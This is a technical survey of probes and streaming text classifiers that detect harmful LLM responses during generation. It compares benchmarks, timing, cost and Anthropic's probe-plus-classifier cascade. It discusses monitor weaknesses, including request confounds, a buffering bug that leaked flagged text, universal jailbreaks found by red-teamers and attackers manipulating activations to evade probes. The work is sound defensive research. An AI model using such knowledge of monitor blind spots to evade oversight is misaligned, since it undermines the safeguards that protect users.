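A request with a 0.95 probability of being harmful gets a risk score of 0.10 if the model's probability of complying is 0.10, and 0.86 if that probability is 0.90. A probe that only detected harmful requests would give both cases the same score.

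The split makes sense for the models Han and colleagues studied. On SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B complied 58% of the time, so the harmfulness of a request was a poor predictor of whether a harmful answer would follow. When they projected the model's activations onto two dimensions, the line separating harmful from harmless requests was nearly at right angles to the line separating refusals from compliance, at least in the deeper layers.

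At the last token of the prompt, the predictor that combines the request and compliance probes had an F1 score above 85% using one of the last few layers. A single probe trained directly on whether the response would be harmful scored at least four points lower. Letting the model write three tokens first raised the combined F1 above 90%. The extra tokens improved the compliance probe but worsened the request probe, so the best version applies the request probe before the model starts writing and the compliance probe a few tokens later.

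The first three tokens of a response can be enough to reveal a refusal. A response that begins "I'm sorry, but" probably won't continue with instructions, and an ordinary text classifier could learn this too. The improvement after three tokens may therefore come partly from the written text. The 85% at the last prompt token can't come from the response's text, because none has been written yet, but a reader who knew which kinds of request the model usually refuses might also predict a good share of the outcomes.

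The errors show how much the predictor depends on the request. It often missed harmful questions hidden among harmless ones, and it did poorly on subjects such as religious promotion and financial advice. It raised false alarms on questions about historical events and about violent games or films. In one case it correctly classified a request as harmful but wrongly predicted that the model would comply, apparently because the request asked for an unusual speaking style.

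The formula also assumes that only harmful requests lead to harmful answers. "How can I contact her?" is a normal question, so SafeSwitch should give it a low probability of being harmful. The product would then stay low even if the model were about to write the woman's private phone number.

### Refusals and late onsets as controls

A benchmark can test whether a monitor tracks the request or the answer by changing one and keeping the other fixed. If the request stays harmful but the model refuses, a monitor that tracks the answer should not raise an alarm. If the answer starts with a long harmless stretch, the monitor's score should stay low until near the harmful part.

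The Sing Team built the six-tier SingStreamBench around these two controls because older datasets contained few such cases. In most of the unsafe responses in those datasets, the harm starts near the beginning, so a monitor can score well by reacting to the request or the first few words.

| Tier | Query | Response | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Original | Original | Ordinary performance |
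| 1 | Harmful | Refusal | False alarms caused by the request |
| 2 | Original | Harmless opening, continued harmlessly | False alarms caused by the opening |
| 3 | Original | Background or disclaimer, then harmful answer | Detection after a late onset |
| 4 | Original with added background | Original harmful answer | Detection with a complicated query |
| 5 | One harmful question among harmless ones | Harmless answers, then the harmful one | Complicated query and late onset together |

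To find the onset, the team split each response into sentences and showed a language model the first sentence, then the first two, and so on. The onset is the start of the sentence that first made the text unsafe. This avoids having to decide whether a single word such as "mix" is harmful on its own. A high score from a monitor therefore counts as correct at the first word of the harmful sentence, which may come a dozen tokens before the dangerous detail. The main version of the dataset has 210 samples that people checked by hand, and a larger version has 2,428.

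The controls make a difference. On FineHarm, an older dataset with labels for individual tokens, SingProbe and the strict 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard that reads text, both had a token AUROC of 0.955. On SingStreamBench, SingProbe scored 0.960 and Qwen3Guard-Stream 0.868. One would expect this gap if the text guard relied more on the request or on the position in the response. However, the Sing Team designed both the benchmark and SingProbe's training data, and that data already paired harmful requests with refusals.

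SingStreamBench mainly tests detection, and it penalises some correct forecasts. The harmless openings in tier 2 come from samples in which such an opening was followed by something else, sometimes harm. A perfect forecaster would give such an opening its true risk, perhaps 0.4, but the benchmark would count a high score as an error because this continuation was harmless.

A monitor can also pass the refusal test without foresight. Once the model has written "I can't help with that", the text is evidence that the answer is safe. A low score on refusals shows that the monitor's score depends on the response, but not that the monitor can predict what the response will contain.

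### AERIC and harm within sixteen tokens

*AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor trained specifically on harm that is about to begin. If the onset is at token $o$, the training label at token $t$ is

$$z_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 0 \leq o - t \leq 16 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If a private number starts at token 40, tokens 24 to 40 get the label 1, and all other tokens, including the rest of the number, get 0. Under this labeling, a correct warning comes at most 16 tokens before the number starts.

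The onsets come from FineHarm, whose creators had a language model label whole sentences and then marked the content words in the harmful ones. The Sing Team checked these labels by hand and found a lot of noise. An onset that is off by one sentence can put the whole 16-token window in the wrong place.

AERIC adds three scores at every token:

$$g_t = f_t - \alpha c_t + \beta r_t$$

The hazard score $f_t$ predicts the label above. The support score $c_t$ is high when the response looks safe, supportive or calming, so subtracting it reduces false alarms on sensitive but appropriate answers. The residual score $r_t$ measures how the current activation differs from a summary of the prompt's activations. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weights, and a moving average smooths the total.

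AERIC's residual score addresses the request confound most directly. AERIC trains it on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt, with a loss that pushes the unsafe answer's score above the safe one's. Because both answers share a prompt, the score can't separate them using the request alone, a safeguard the hazard score lacks.

The developers tested AERIC on two open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B-it. They used DiaSafety, a set of chatbot replies whose harm often depends on the conversation, and Harmful Advice, in which bad recommendations can sound reasonable. The table gives AUROC, with a 95% confidence interval in brackets.

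| Monitor | DiaSafety | Harmful Advice |
|---|---|---|
| AERIC on Qwen3-8B | 0.714 (0.684–0.743) | 0.858 (0.822–0.893) |
| AERIC on Gemma-4-E4B-it | 0.718 (0.688–0.747) | 0.829 (0.786–0.869) |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B | 0.683 (0.651–0.713) | 0.822 (0.783–0.858) |

AERIC has the higher values, but the intervals overlap. More importantly for timing, these figures use each response's final smoothed score. They measure how well AERIC ranks finished answers, so a monitor could do well on them without giving an early warning.

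AERIC's good performance here also comes from the scores it adds to its forecast. On Harmful Advice with Qwen3-8B, the hazard score, which is the forecast, had an AUROC of 0.687 alone. Adding the support score raised it to 0.843, and adding the residual score raised it to 0.858. The hazard score's lower AUROC is not very surprising, because the formula gives tokens after the onset a label of 0, so the score need not be high by the end of a harmful answer.

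To measure timing, the developers gave the models harmful prompts from two collections, HarmBench DirectRequest (320 prompts) and SocialHarmBench (584), and recorded when AERIC first raised an alarm.

| Model and prompts | Alarm within 8 tokens | Alarm within 64 tokens | Mean tokens withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HarmBench | 57.5% | 64.4% | 32.5 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it, HarmBench | 34.4% | 46.6% | 23.5 |
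| Qwen3-8B, SocialHarmBench | 63.5% | 68.5% | 32.8 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it, SocialHarmBench | 67.6% | 73.6% | 41.9 |

Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B flagged between 2.7% and 6.0% of the prompts within eight tokens, and between 7.2% and 32.8% within 64. The withheld tokens are those the user would have seen without an alarm. The averages count prompts that never triggered an alarm as zero, so the averages for flagged prompts alone are higher.

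These alarms are fast, but it isn't clear what they respond to. Every prompt in both collections is a harmful request, and the measure counts an alarm on a refusal as a success. The developers used a system prompt that told the models to answer directly, without refusals or disclaimers. This probably reduced refusals but doesn't guarantee harmful answers, so the withheld tokens may include harmless introductions and refusals as well as dangerous instructions.

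The timing of the alarms also suggests that the monitor may be detecting harmful requests rather than forecasting harmful answers. In three of the four settings, about nine in ten of the alarms that came within 64 tokens came within the first eight. For Gemma on HarmBench, the share was roughly three in four. Eight tokens into an answer, most of what the model has processed is still the prompt, so a detector of harmful requests would raise many alarms at the start and few afterwards. A forecaster might produce the same pattern if nearly all the answers turned harmful in their first sentence. Labelling where each answer turns harmful would show which explanation is right, because it would give an actual lead time and identify the answers that never turn harmful.

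The comparison with the other guards isn't fair either. AERIC's developers used separate calibration data to choose the threshold that caught the most harmful responses within 16 tokens while flagging at most 10% of the safe ones. The other guards kept their default decision rules, which may allow far fewer false alarms. Any guard will raise more alarms, and raise them earlier, if its operator accepts more false ones. To compare speed fairly, the developers would have to set every guard to the same false positive rate.

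A 10% false-alarm rate is high. Cunningham and colleagues set their threshold to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Lowering AERIC's limit to 5% on the same calibration data reduced the share of harmful responses it caught within 16 tokens from 90% to 77% on Qwen3-8B. The two prompt collections contain no harmless requests, so they can't show whether the 10% limit holds on new data. The share caught within 16 tokens did fall on new data, from 90% on the calibration data to 59% on HarmBench.

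### Forecasting from text alone

StreamGuard, the text-only guard from the first section, learns to predict future risk without limiting it to a 16-token window. Kavumba and colleagues train it on the average risk over 16 rollouts, except at the last token of a response, where they use the label of the completed text.

They sampled rollouts only for responses to unsafe prompts, because all the unsafe responses in their training data came from such prompts. This saves a lot of computation, but it builds the request confound into the training targets. The training examples include no innocent questions that lead to harmful answers, which encourages the model to treat an unsafe request as a precondition for risk.

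The main timing test used 813 unsafe responses from a benchmark that marks the harmful sentence in each. The table compares the 8-billion-parameter versions of StreamGuard and the strict Qwen3Guard-Stream. Qwen3Guard-Stream learned to find the point where text has already become unsafe.

| Guard | On time | Late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

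An alarm is "on time" if it comes by the end of the marked sentence. Kavumba and colleagues chose the end because such sentences often start with neutral words, and the labels don't identify which word is harmful. An alarm on the last word of a sentence that gives a dangerous instruction therefore counts as on time, even though the user may already have read the whole instruction.

StreamGuard's 2.7-point advantage comes from missing fewer harmful responses. It was late slightly more often than its rival, so the test doesn't show that it catches harmful responses sooner.

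In 91% of the responses, the marked sentence was the first one. A guard that raised its alarm right after reading the request would have been on time in all of these. The marked sentence came later in only about 73 responses, so only these could show whether a guard stays silent through harmless text and then raises an alarm. The test also had no harmless responses, so a guard that always raised an alarm would have been on time every time. A separate test partly covers this gap. On harmless responses that resemble harmful ones, StreamGuard had a false positive rate of 4.5%, compared with 4.6% for its rival.

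The clearest evidence about timing comes from comparing training targets. Kavumba and colleagues trained on the average of the 16 rollout scores, and also tried the highest or the lowest score.

| Training target | On time | Late | Missed | False positives on harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest of the rollout scores | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Average | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
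| Lowest of the rollout scores | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

A guard trained with the highest score as its target learns to raise an alarm when any plausible continuation is harmful, while one trained with the lowest score learns to raise it only when every sampled continuation is. Switching from the highest score to the lowest increased late alarms from 1.2% to 9.0%. The earlier alarms from the highest-score target came with more false positives, as in the invented phone example.

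Timing also depended on which model produced the rollouts. A guard trained only on rollouts from a Llama model was on time in 93.8% of cases, compared with 85.9% for one trained on rollouts from a Qwen model.

### Alarms at the moment of harm

Some monitors check what the model has already written rather than forecast what it will write. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) check the unfinished response at a random 20% of generation steps. At each check, they add the words "Note that this is" to a copy of the response and measure the probability the model assigns to the ending "illegal and unethical". They stop the response if that probability is high. They fine-tune the model that does the checking to make this signal clearer, while the original model writes the answer.

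The check works best just after harmful content appears and much less well later, so it gives no advance warning. If checks run at a random fifth of the steps, the first one comes on average four tokens after the content begins. That delay is small for long instructions, but a phone number of eight one-character tokens has a 17% chance of being complete before any check runs.

Zhao and colleagues' results also show that waiting longer doesn't always make detection easier. *Bleeding Pathways* similarly finds that the difference between activations for safe and harmful responses shrinks as generation continues. Later text gives a monitor more evidence, but that evidence may be harder to read with a probe. A probe that does well at the last token of the prompt therefore needs separate tests at tokens 20 and 200 of the response, using the same threshold as in deployment.

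## Are internal monitors better than output filters?

An output filter needs only text, so the same filter works with any model, but the operator has to run a second model to read that text. An internal monitor reuses numbers that the monitored model has already computed, so it clearly needs less computation, but it works only with that model. It is less clear whether internal monitors catch more harm, or catch it sooner, partly because the developers of one of the competing systems ran most of the comparisons.

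### Finished text and growing text

The simplest output filter reads a finished response once. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes one such filter, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Gen, a language model that receives a safety policy and the conversation, then writes a verdict of safe, controversial or unsafe. It also names the type of harm and notes whether the response was a refusal. "Controversial" covers text on which reasonable policies differ. The operator treats such text as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode.

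An operator can also run this filter while the response is still growing. The Qwen Team simulated this by resubmitting the whole response so far after every 32 new tokens. With a response of $n$ tokens and a check every $k$ tokens, the filter reads

$$k + 2k + \dots + n = \frac{n}{2}\left(\frac{n}{k} + 1\right)$$

tokens in total. For 1,024 tokens and a check every 32, that is 16,896 tokens, or 16.5 times the length of the response. Doubling the length of the response nearly quadruples the reading. Much of this work is avoidable if the software stores the filter's results for earlier tokens. Cunningham and colleagues rely on such storage for a classifier that reads responses in batches.

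A native streaming filter stores those results by design, reading each token once and giving a verdict after each one. Streaming is harder than filtering finished text, because the filter can't take back an alarm after reading the rest of the sentence. *NExT-Guard* (2026), which compares several streaming monitors, counts a response as unsafe if the monitor triggers at any point.

### Qwen3Guard-Stream step by step

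Qwen3Guard-Stream receives the user's prompt at the same time as the assistant does. It classifies the prompt at the last token, and the surrounding software continues or stops based on the result. It then receives each token of the response as the assistant generates it, and outputs probabilities for the labels safe, controversial and unsafe.

Qwen3Guard-Stream produces both verdicts with small classifiers on its own last-layer activations. It is therefore built much like a probe, but on a second model that reads the text rather than on the model that writes it.

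To train it, the Qwen Team needed to find the token at which each harmful response becomes harmful. At each token, several language models continue the response from that point, and Qwen3Guard-Gen classifies the completed responses. If at least 85% of these are unsafe or controversial, the token is a candidate for the onset. A larger model then classifies only the text up to that token, with instructions not to guess what comes next. The onset is the first token that passes both tests, and every token from there on gets the response's label.

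Suppose that 14 of 16 continuations (88%) of "You can reach her at" disclose a private number. The prefix passes the first test but fails the second because it is harmless, so the onset is placed inside the number instead. The Qwen Team added the second test because models sometimes produce harmful text from a harmless prefix. With this test, the labels mostly mark harm already in the text rather than harm to come, even though sampled continuations helped to produce them.

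Qwen3Guard-Stream raises an alarm only after it rates two consecutive tokens unsafe or controversial. Its average F1 on English responses is lower than Qwen3Guard-Gen's, at 81.8 versus 83.7 with 4 billion parameters and 81.1 versus 83.9 with 8 billion. These averages use whichever mode, strict or loose, did better on each benchmark, so they overstate how well both filters would perform for an operator, who has to choose a mode in advance.

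The Qwen Team also tested when Qwen3Guard-Stream first flags a response, using what appear to be the 813 responses that Kavumba and colleagues later used. In about 86% of them, the first flagged token was inside the marked sentence. That sentence was nearly always the first one, so the high score is little evidence of whether the filter can avoid flagging a long harmless opening.

### What holding text back costs

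If the software holds back $B$ tokens in a buffer and the model writes $r$ tokens a second, the text appears $B/r$ seconds late. Holding back 50 tokens at 50 tokens a second delays the display by one second. The user waits only once, because after the buffer fills, one token leaves it for every token that enters. At the same speed, holding back a whole response of 1,000 tokens would delay it by 20 seconds.

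In return for the delay, a buffer lets the filter raise its alarm after harmful content begins. With a buffer of 50 tokens, an alarm 40 tokens after the onset still comes before the user has read anything harmful. An operator can therefore measure a monitor's early warning by the buffering delay it would save. *AERIC* trains its hazard score to give at most 16 tokens of warning. At 50 tokens a second, that warning could replace a 16-token buffer and save 0.32 seconds. The delay from smoothing a probe's scores is similarly small, at 0.16 seconds for eight tokens of lag.

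For text that a person reads on a screen, forecasting a few tokens ahead gains a fraction of a second, and less as models get faster. Forecasting is more useful to an operator who can't delay the output at all, or who wants to prevent the model from generating the harmful text.

### What activations can add

A model computes its activations from the prefix and its own weights. Anyone with both could run the model again and get the same activations, apart from small numerical differences. In the notation of mutual information, for a fixed model and any future property $Y$ of the response,

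$$I(Y; h) \leq I(Y; \text{prefix})$$

where $h$ is the activations computed from that prefix. Activations therefore contain no hidden facts about the user or the request. A text filter with the same weights and enough computation could always do as well.

Activations have two advantages that a text filter lacks in practice: the model has already done the computation, and they reflect what this particular model is disposed to write. Suppose one assistant continues "You can reach her at" with a private number in 10% of runs, and another, which has memorised the number, does so in 60%. A text filter has to give both the same score because the text so far is identical. If the two assistants produce that text equally often, the filter's best estimate is 35%, which is wrong for both. A probe on each model could learn the right rate.

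Training a separate text filter on each assistant's responses would remove part of this advantage, because each filter would learn how often its assistant leaks numbers in general. But the filter would still struggle to tell whose numbers the assistant has memorised. Activations should therefore help most where the outcome depends on something in the weights, such as a memorised fact or a tendency to comply. They should help least where the harm is evident from the text itself, as with weapons instructions, which are recognisable whoever wrote them.

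Monitors that read activations should have an advantage in detecting invented facts, because a false sentence can look exactly like a true one. *SingProbe Technical Report* describes a test on Ling-3.0-flash's own answers to seven sets of questions. SingProbe detected false statements with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.65 for the best competing method. But the competing methods also read activations, so the result doesn't show how well a text filter would have done.

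An experiment at Peking University suggests that much of the success of some probes comes from the text alone. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) studied finished responses from a 14-billion-parameter model that had lost much of its safety training through further fine-tuning. They ran the responses through a separate 32-billion-parameter model and applied a probe to that second model's activations. Replacing the flagged responses with refusals cut the average success rate of two kinds of attack from 50.0% to 4.2%. The probe had no access to the activations of the model that wrote the responses, so it was working as a text filter that used an unusually large model to read the text.

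### SingProbe against Qwen3Guard-Stream

Ant Group's comparison favours its own internal monitor. The table gives token-level AUROC for SingProbe on Ling-3.0-flash and for the strict 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Stream, which had the best average of the four versions tested.

| Test set | Who built it | SingProbe | Qwen3Guard-Stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| SingStreamBench | Ant Group | 0.960 | 0.890 |
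| SingStreamBench-Full | Ant Group | 0.929 | 0.853 |
| FineHarm | Outside researchers | 0.955 | 0.954 |
| Average | | 0.948 | 0.899 |

SingProbe outperforms Qwen3Guard-Stream only on the two test sets that Ant Group built with a single procedure, and the systems tie on FineHarm. The advantage may still be real, because Ant Group's sets contain more refusals and more responses that become harmful late. But Ant Group also trained SingProbe on data labelled under its own definitions of harm, while Qwen3Guard-Stream was trained on Alibaba's, so some of Qwen3Guard-Stream's errors may be disagreements about policy.

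These tests also replay fixed responses from existing datasets through Ling-3.0-flash. The activations reflect how Ling processes text that it mostly didn't write, so the tests can't show whether SingProbe benefits from Ling's own dispositions. Testing that requires letting the model write its own responses. Ant Group did this with two Ling models on three collections of prompts, and compared SingProbe with three text-based judges. The table gives average F1.

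| Detector | Responses by Ling-3.0-tiny | Responses by Ling-3.0-flash |
|---|---|---|
| SingProbe | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.52 | 0.59 |

SingProbe came last on the smaller model but had the best F1 on the larger one, although its accuracy there, 96.4%, was within about 0.3 points of every rival's. An internal monitor's quality depends on the model it monitors, and a small model's activations may be less useful. A text filter of fixed size doesn't rely on those activations, so an operator of a small model might do better with one.

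The labels in this test came from the majority vote of the other three detectors, which limits what the test can show. When SingProbe was tested, those three detectors all used only text, so if it correctly flagged a harmful response that they all missed, the test would count that as a mistake. Testing whether activations reveal anything extra requires labels from people, or at least from judges with more information than the competing filters.

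### The difference in cost

The strongest argument for internal monitors is that they add little delay. Ant Group measured SingProbe on prompts of 8,192 tokens and responses of 1,024, with between 1 and 32 requests running at once. SingProbe added between 0.18% and 0.45% to the time between tokens. Running it on the prompt as well added roughly 1% to 2% to the wait for the first token.

*AERIC* directly compares delays. In its test, Qwen3-8B wrote up to 64 tokens in reply to each of 63 harmful prompts, running on a single graphics processor.

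| Monitor | Added time |
|---|---|
| AERIC | 2.34% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B | 79.40% |
| ShieldGemma-9B, every 8 tokens | 158.73% |
| WildGuard-7B, every 8 tokens | 216.74% |

On the prompts from HarmBench, for example, the average reply took 1.21 seconds without a monitor, 1.24 with AERIC and 2.15 with Qwen3Guard-Stream.

These conditions put text filters at a disadvantage. The filters were about half the size of the model they guarded, or about the same size. The same filter would add a much smaller percentage of overhead to a model ten times as large. ShieldGemma and WildGuard are also designed for finished text, so the developers had to run them repeatedly on growing prefixes. A filter that checks every 8 tokens and stores nothing between checks reads 288 tokens to cover a 64-token reply. An operator could also run the filter on separate hardware while the model continues to write, which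 would increase costs more than delay.

AERIC's accuracy results benefit from using test sets that other groups built. Its developers trained it on about 1,000 responses from FineHarm, some safe advice, and pairs of safe and unsafe answers from Anthropic's public data, then tested it on the unrelated DiaSafety and Harmful Advice collections. Its small lead over Qwen3Guard-Stream on those collections is weak evidence that AERIC is more accurate, but good evidence that a monitor with 387 trainable parameters in its scoring heads can rank these responses about as well as a 4-billion-parameter filter.

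### When the alarms came

Guan and colleagues compared existing types of probe with text filters on new responses from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They used a public safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, to train a 7-billion-parameter text filter and four probes on one layer of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They also tested a second filter, Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, without modifying it. The table leaves out two of the probes, which scored between or below the others on most measures.

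| Monitor | AUROC, finished responses | Harmful responses caught during generation | Median position of first alarm | Safe responses with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over all tokens | 0.982 | 90.8% | 29.1% | 8.1% |
| Probe, rolling windows | 0.971 | 91.3% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| Fine-tuned text model | 0.995 | 57.5% | 15.8% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B | 0.996 | 94.8% | 3.4% | 5.8% |

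The positions are percentages of the response's length and cover only the harmful responses that each monitor caught. In a 300-token response, 3.4% is about token 10 and 14.3% is about token 43. The earliest alarms came from a text filter, the opposite of what we would expect if reading activations gave a large head start.

The timing is hard to interpret because Guan and colleagues did not mark where harm began. An alarm at token 10 might come before the harm, at its onset, or in response to the request alone. Qwen3Guard-Stream also raised more than three times as many false alarms as the rolling probe. A stricter threshold would have reduced its false alarms but probably delayed its correct ones. The rolling probe suits an operator who cares most about not interrupting safe responses.

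The text model and the probes were trained on the same data, so comparing them is the fairest test of their inputs. The text model did better on finished responses, but during generation it missed over 40% of the harmful responses and flagged about one in six safe ones. Its scores on partial text may have been unreliable because it was trained on complete exchanges, but the rolling probe, which averages over recent tokens, had the same training data and did far better during generation.

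The probes' thresholds were less dependable on finished responses. With thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate, the actual rate on the test responses was 6.8% for the rolling probe, 2.1% for Qwen3Guard-Stream and 0.2% for the fine-tuned text model. With a 5% target, the averaging probe flagged 19.0% of safe responses and Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 5.6%. An operator who relied on the probes' thresholds would have refused several times as many harmless answers as planned, even though the probes' AUROC was only slightly lower.

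Qwen3Guard-Stream needed about 760,000 times as much extra computation as the rolling probe. The probe has this advantage only when it reads activations that the model has computed anyway. Running the text through a separate model to obtain activations, as in the experiment with the 14-billion-parameter model, takes as much computation as running a large text filter.

### Anthropic's classifiers

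Anthropic started with text filters and later added a probe. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first system, which protects against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its "constitution" lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content in plain language. A language model generated training examples from this list, and the team used them to train other language models as classifiers. One classifier read the prompt, and another read the response as it streamed. Although it read only text, the second classifier learned to predict from each prefix whether the complete response would be harmful.

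The team invited 405 people to attack an early version, with rewards of up to $15,000. The goal was to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that defeats the safeguards on nearly all questions in a field. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. One report seemed to succeed, but the cause was an error in the surrounding software, which kept sending text for up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged it, or just over two and a half seconds at 50 tokens a second. Neither an internal nor an external classifier can compensate for this kind of error.

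The early version refused far too many harmless requests. A later version blocked over 95% of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the prompt classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the prompt, because some responses are recognisable as harmful only in that context. The exchange classifier was more robust but used 50% more compute. They then put a smaller text classifier in front of a larger one, so that only about 10% of traffic reached the larger one.

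In the final system, a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 monitors every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a text classifier built on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines their logits:

$$z = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the thresholds for the probe and the combined score are both 0. An exchange with a probe logit of 1 goes to the classifier. If the classifier gives it −4, the combined score is −1.25 and the response continues. If the probe logit is 3 and the classifier logit is −1, the combined score is 1.2 and the system stops the response, although the classifier alone would have let it through. An exchange with a probe logit of −2 never reaches the classifier, even if the classifier would have given it 6. The probe's threshold therefore has to be low enough to catch nearly every harmful exchange. The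 probe sent about 5.5% of real traffic to the classifier.

The table compares the systems, with computation scaled so that the first-generation safeguards equal 100. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Computation | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
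|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system needs about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier. Using two text classifiers in sequence, along with newer models and more efficient software, first reduced the computation by a factor of 5.4. Updating the larger classifier accounted for a threefold reduction by itself. Replacing the first text classifier with a probe then reduced the computation by a further factor of about 8. The final system also needs about 29 times less computation than the first-generation safeguards. If those safeguards still added 24% to the computation needed to run the model, the new ones would add less than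 1%.

The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, in which the system scored real traffic in parallel with normal service. Cunningham and colleagues contrast it with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. The comparison in the table is less favorable. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the first-generation system refused 0.073%, and both systems without a probe refused slightly less than 0.05%. The probe saved a lot of computation but didn't lower the refusal rate.

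The red-teaming results look good but rest on very few events. Over about 1,700 hours, participants found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover, and no universal jailbreak. At the first generation's rate, the 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities. If attempts were independent, there would be a 12% chance of finding one or none. At the exchange classifier's rate, that chance would be nearly even. The results support the claim that adding the probe didn't make the system much weaker, but there are too few events to establish that it made the system stronger. The lack of a universal jailbreak from paid participants also doesn't rule one out, because experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two text classifiers, after substantial effort and with automated tools.

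### Why probes and text classifiers make different errors

The better evidence that a probe adds robustness comes from Cunningham and colleagues' tests on recorded attacks, which they also used to test their training methods. With all classifiers set to the same refusal rate, the probe alone let fewer attacks through than the smaller text classifier and nearly matched the larger one, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Averaging the probe's logits with the larger classifier's worked much better than using either alone, while averaging the two text classifiers helped only a little.

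Combining two classifiers helps only if they fail on different exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues ranked the attacks by each classifier's score and compared the rankings. The two text classifiers' rankings agreed more with each other than the probe's did with the larger text classifier's. The probe had learned from the same kind of data, so the difference probably comes from its inputs and how it works. Training a text classifier changes the weights of its underlying model to suit the task, while a linear probe can only combine what the guarded model already computes to write its answer.

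This may be because the probe picks up what the guarded model is about to do. It may also be because the probe drew on a larger model than either text classifier did, or because different kinds of classifier tend to make different mistakes. Testing the same type of probe on another large model that reads the same text would help to separate these explanations. If that probe helped the text classifier just as much, the guarded model's dispositions would matter little.

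Attackers can also manipulate activations to evade monitors, which is another reason not to rely on a probe alone.

### Who can use an internal monitor

Only someone who runs the model can read its activations. A company that rents a model through a text interface must rely on the provider's monitors or run its own text filter. Text filters are easy to obtain. For example, Qwen offers Qwen3Guard as a free download in three sizes and also uses it in a paid Alibaba Cloud service. The same filter can cover several models and keeps working if the company switches providers.

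A probe must be retrained for each model, because the directions it reads mean something different in another model's activations. Ant Group has released versions of SingProbe for 29 open models, which helps operators of those models but also shows how much work one monitor can require. Updating a model can also make a probe's threshold unreliable, as Shire and Kim found. Updates can affect text filters too, since the updated model may write differently, but the filter's input is still text.

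Retraining a linear probe is quick once the labelled examples exist. Testing it and resetting its threshold take more work, but an AI company can do both as part of each model release. Anthropic's arrangement, in which a probe checks every exchange and a text classifier checks the few that look suspicious, makes sense for a company with its own large model and heavy traffic. A small operator that rents several models would do better with a streaming text filter and a buffer of about a second.

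## What changes when the model reasons or uses tools first?

Many current models write hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. When a user asks how to contact the woman in the news story, the model might write "her mobile number is in the court filing" long before it writes "You can reach her at". That part of the plan is ordinary text, so anyone with access to the reasoning can read it without examining the activations. It can also give much more warning than the 16 tokens that *AERIC* aims for.

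When a model uses tools, an alarm has to stop the harmful action rather than the text requesting it. An agent is a model whose surrounding software carries out actions for it, such as running a command or sending an email. The model requests each action by writing text, known as a tool call, and the action doesn't happen until the software executes the call. If the agent has written the woman's number into an email but the software hasn't sent it, the number hasn't leaked.

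### Predicting the answer from the reasoning

*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) tested how well a monitor could predict from a model's reasoning whether the answer would be harmful. The study used five open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Further training on reasoning problems had made these models less likely to refuse harmful requests. Every prompt in the test was a harmful request, so recognising harmful requests would not have helped a probe predict which answers would be harmful.

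The researchers compressed the last layer's activation at the end of a sentence of reasoning to 50 numbers, then trained a logistic regression probe on those numbers. They compared the probe with methods that read the text, including GPT-4.1-nano, which predicted the outcome from instructions alone, and ModernBERT, a text classifier they fine-tuned for the task. The other text-based methods included the classifiers that come with the benchmarks, which judge whether the reasoning itself is harmful.

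The table shows results on one collection of requests, StrongReject, with 500 tokens of reasoning. PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and each text column gives the best score of any text monitor.

| Model | Probe, F1 | Best text monitor, F1 | Probe, PR-AUC | Best text monitor, PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
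| s1.1-7B | 69.1 | 52.1 | 73.3 | 58.7 |
| s1.1-14B | 54.8 | 46.8 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| s1.1-32B | 75.1 | 66.6 | 83.1 | 76.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.3 | 44.0 | 52.7 | 53.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.0 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 61.1 |

Chan and colleagues emphasise that the probe has the best F1 on every model. On PR-AUC, it clearly wins on only two of the five models, and it loses by about 7 points on R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Some of its F1 advantage may therefore come from where each monitor's threshold was set rather than from better information.

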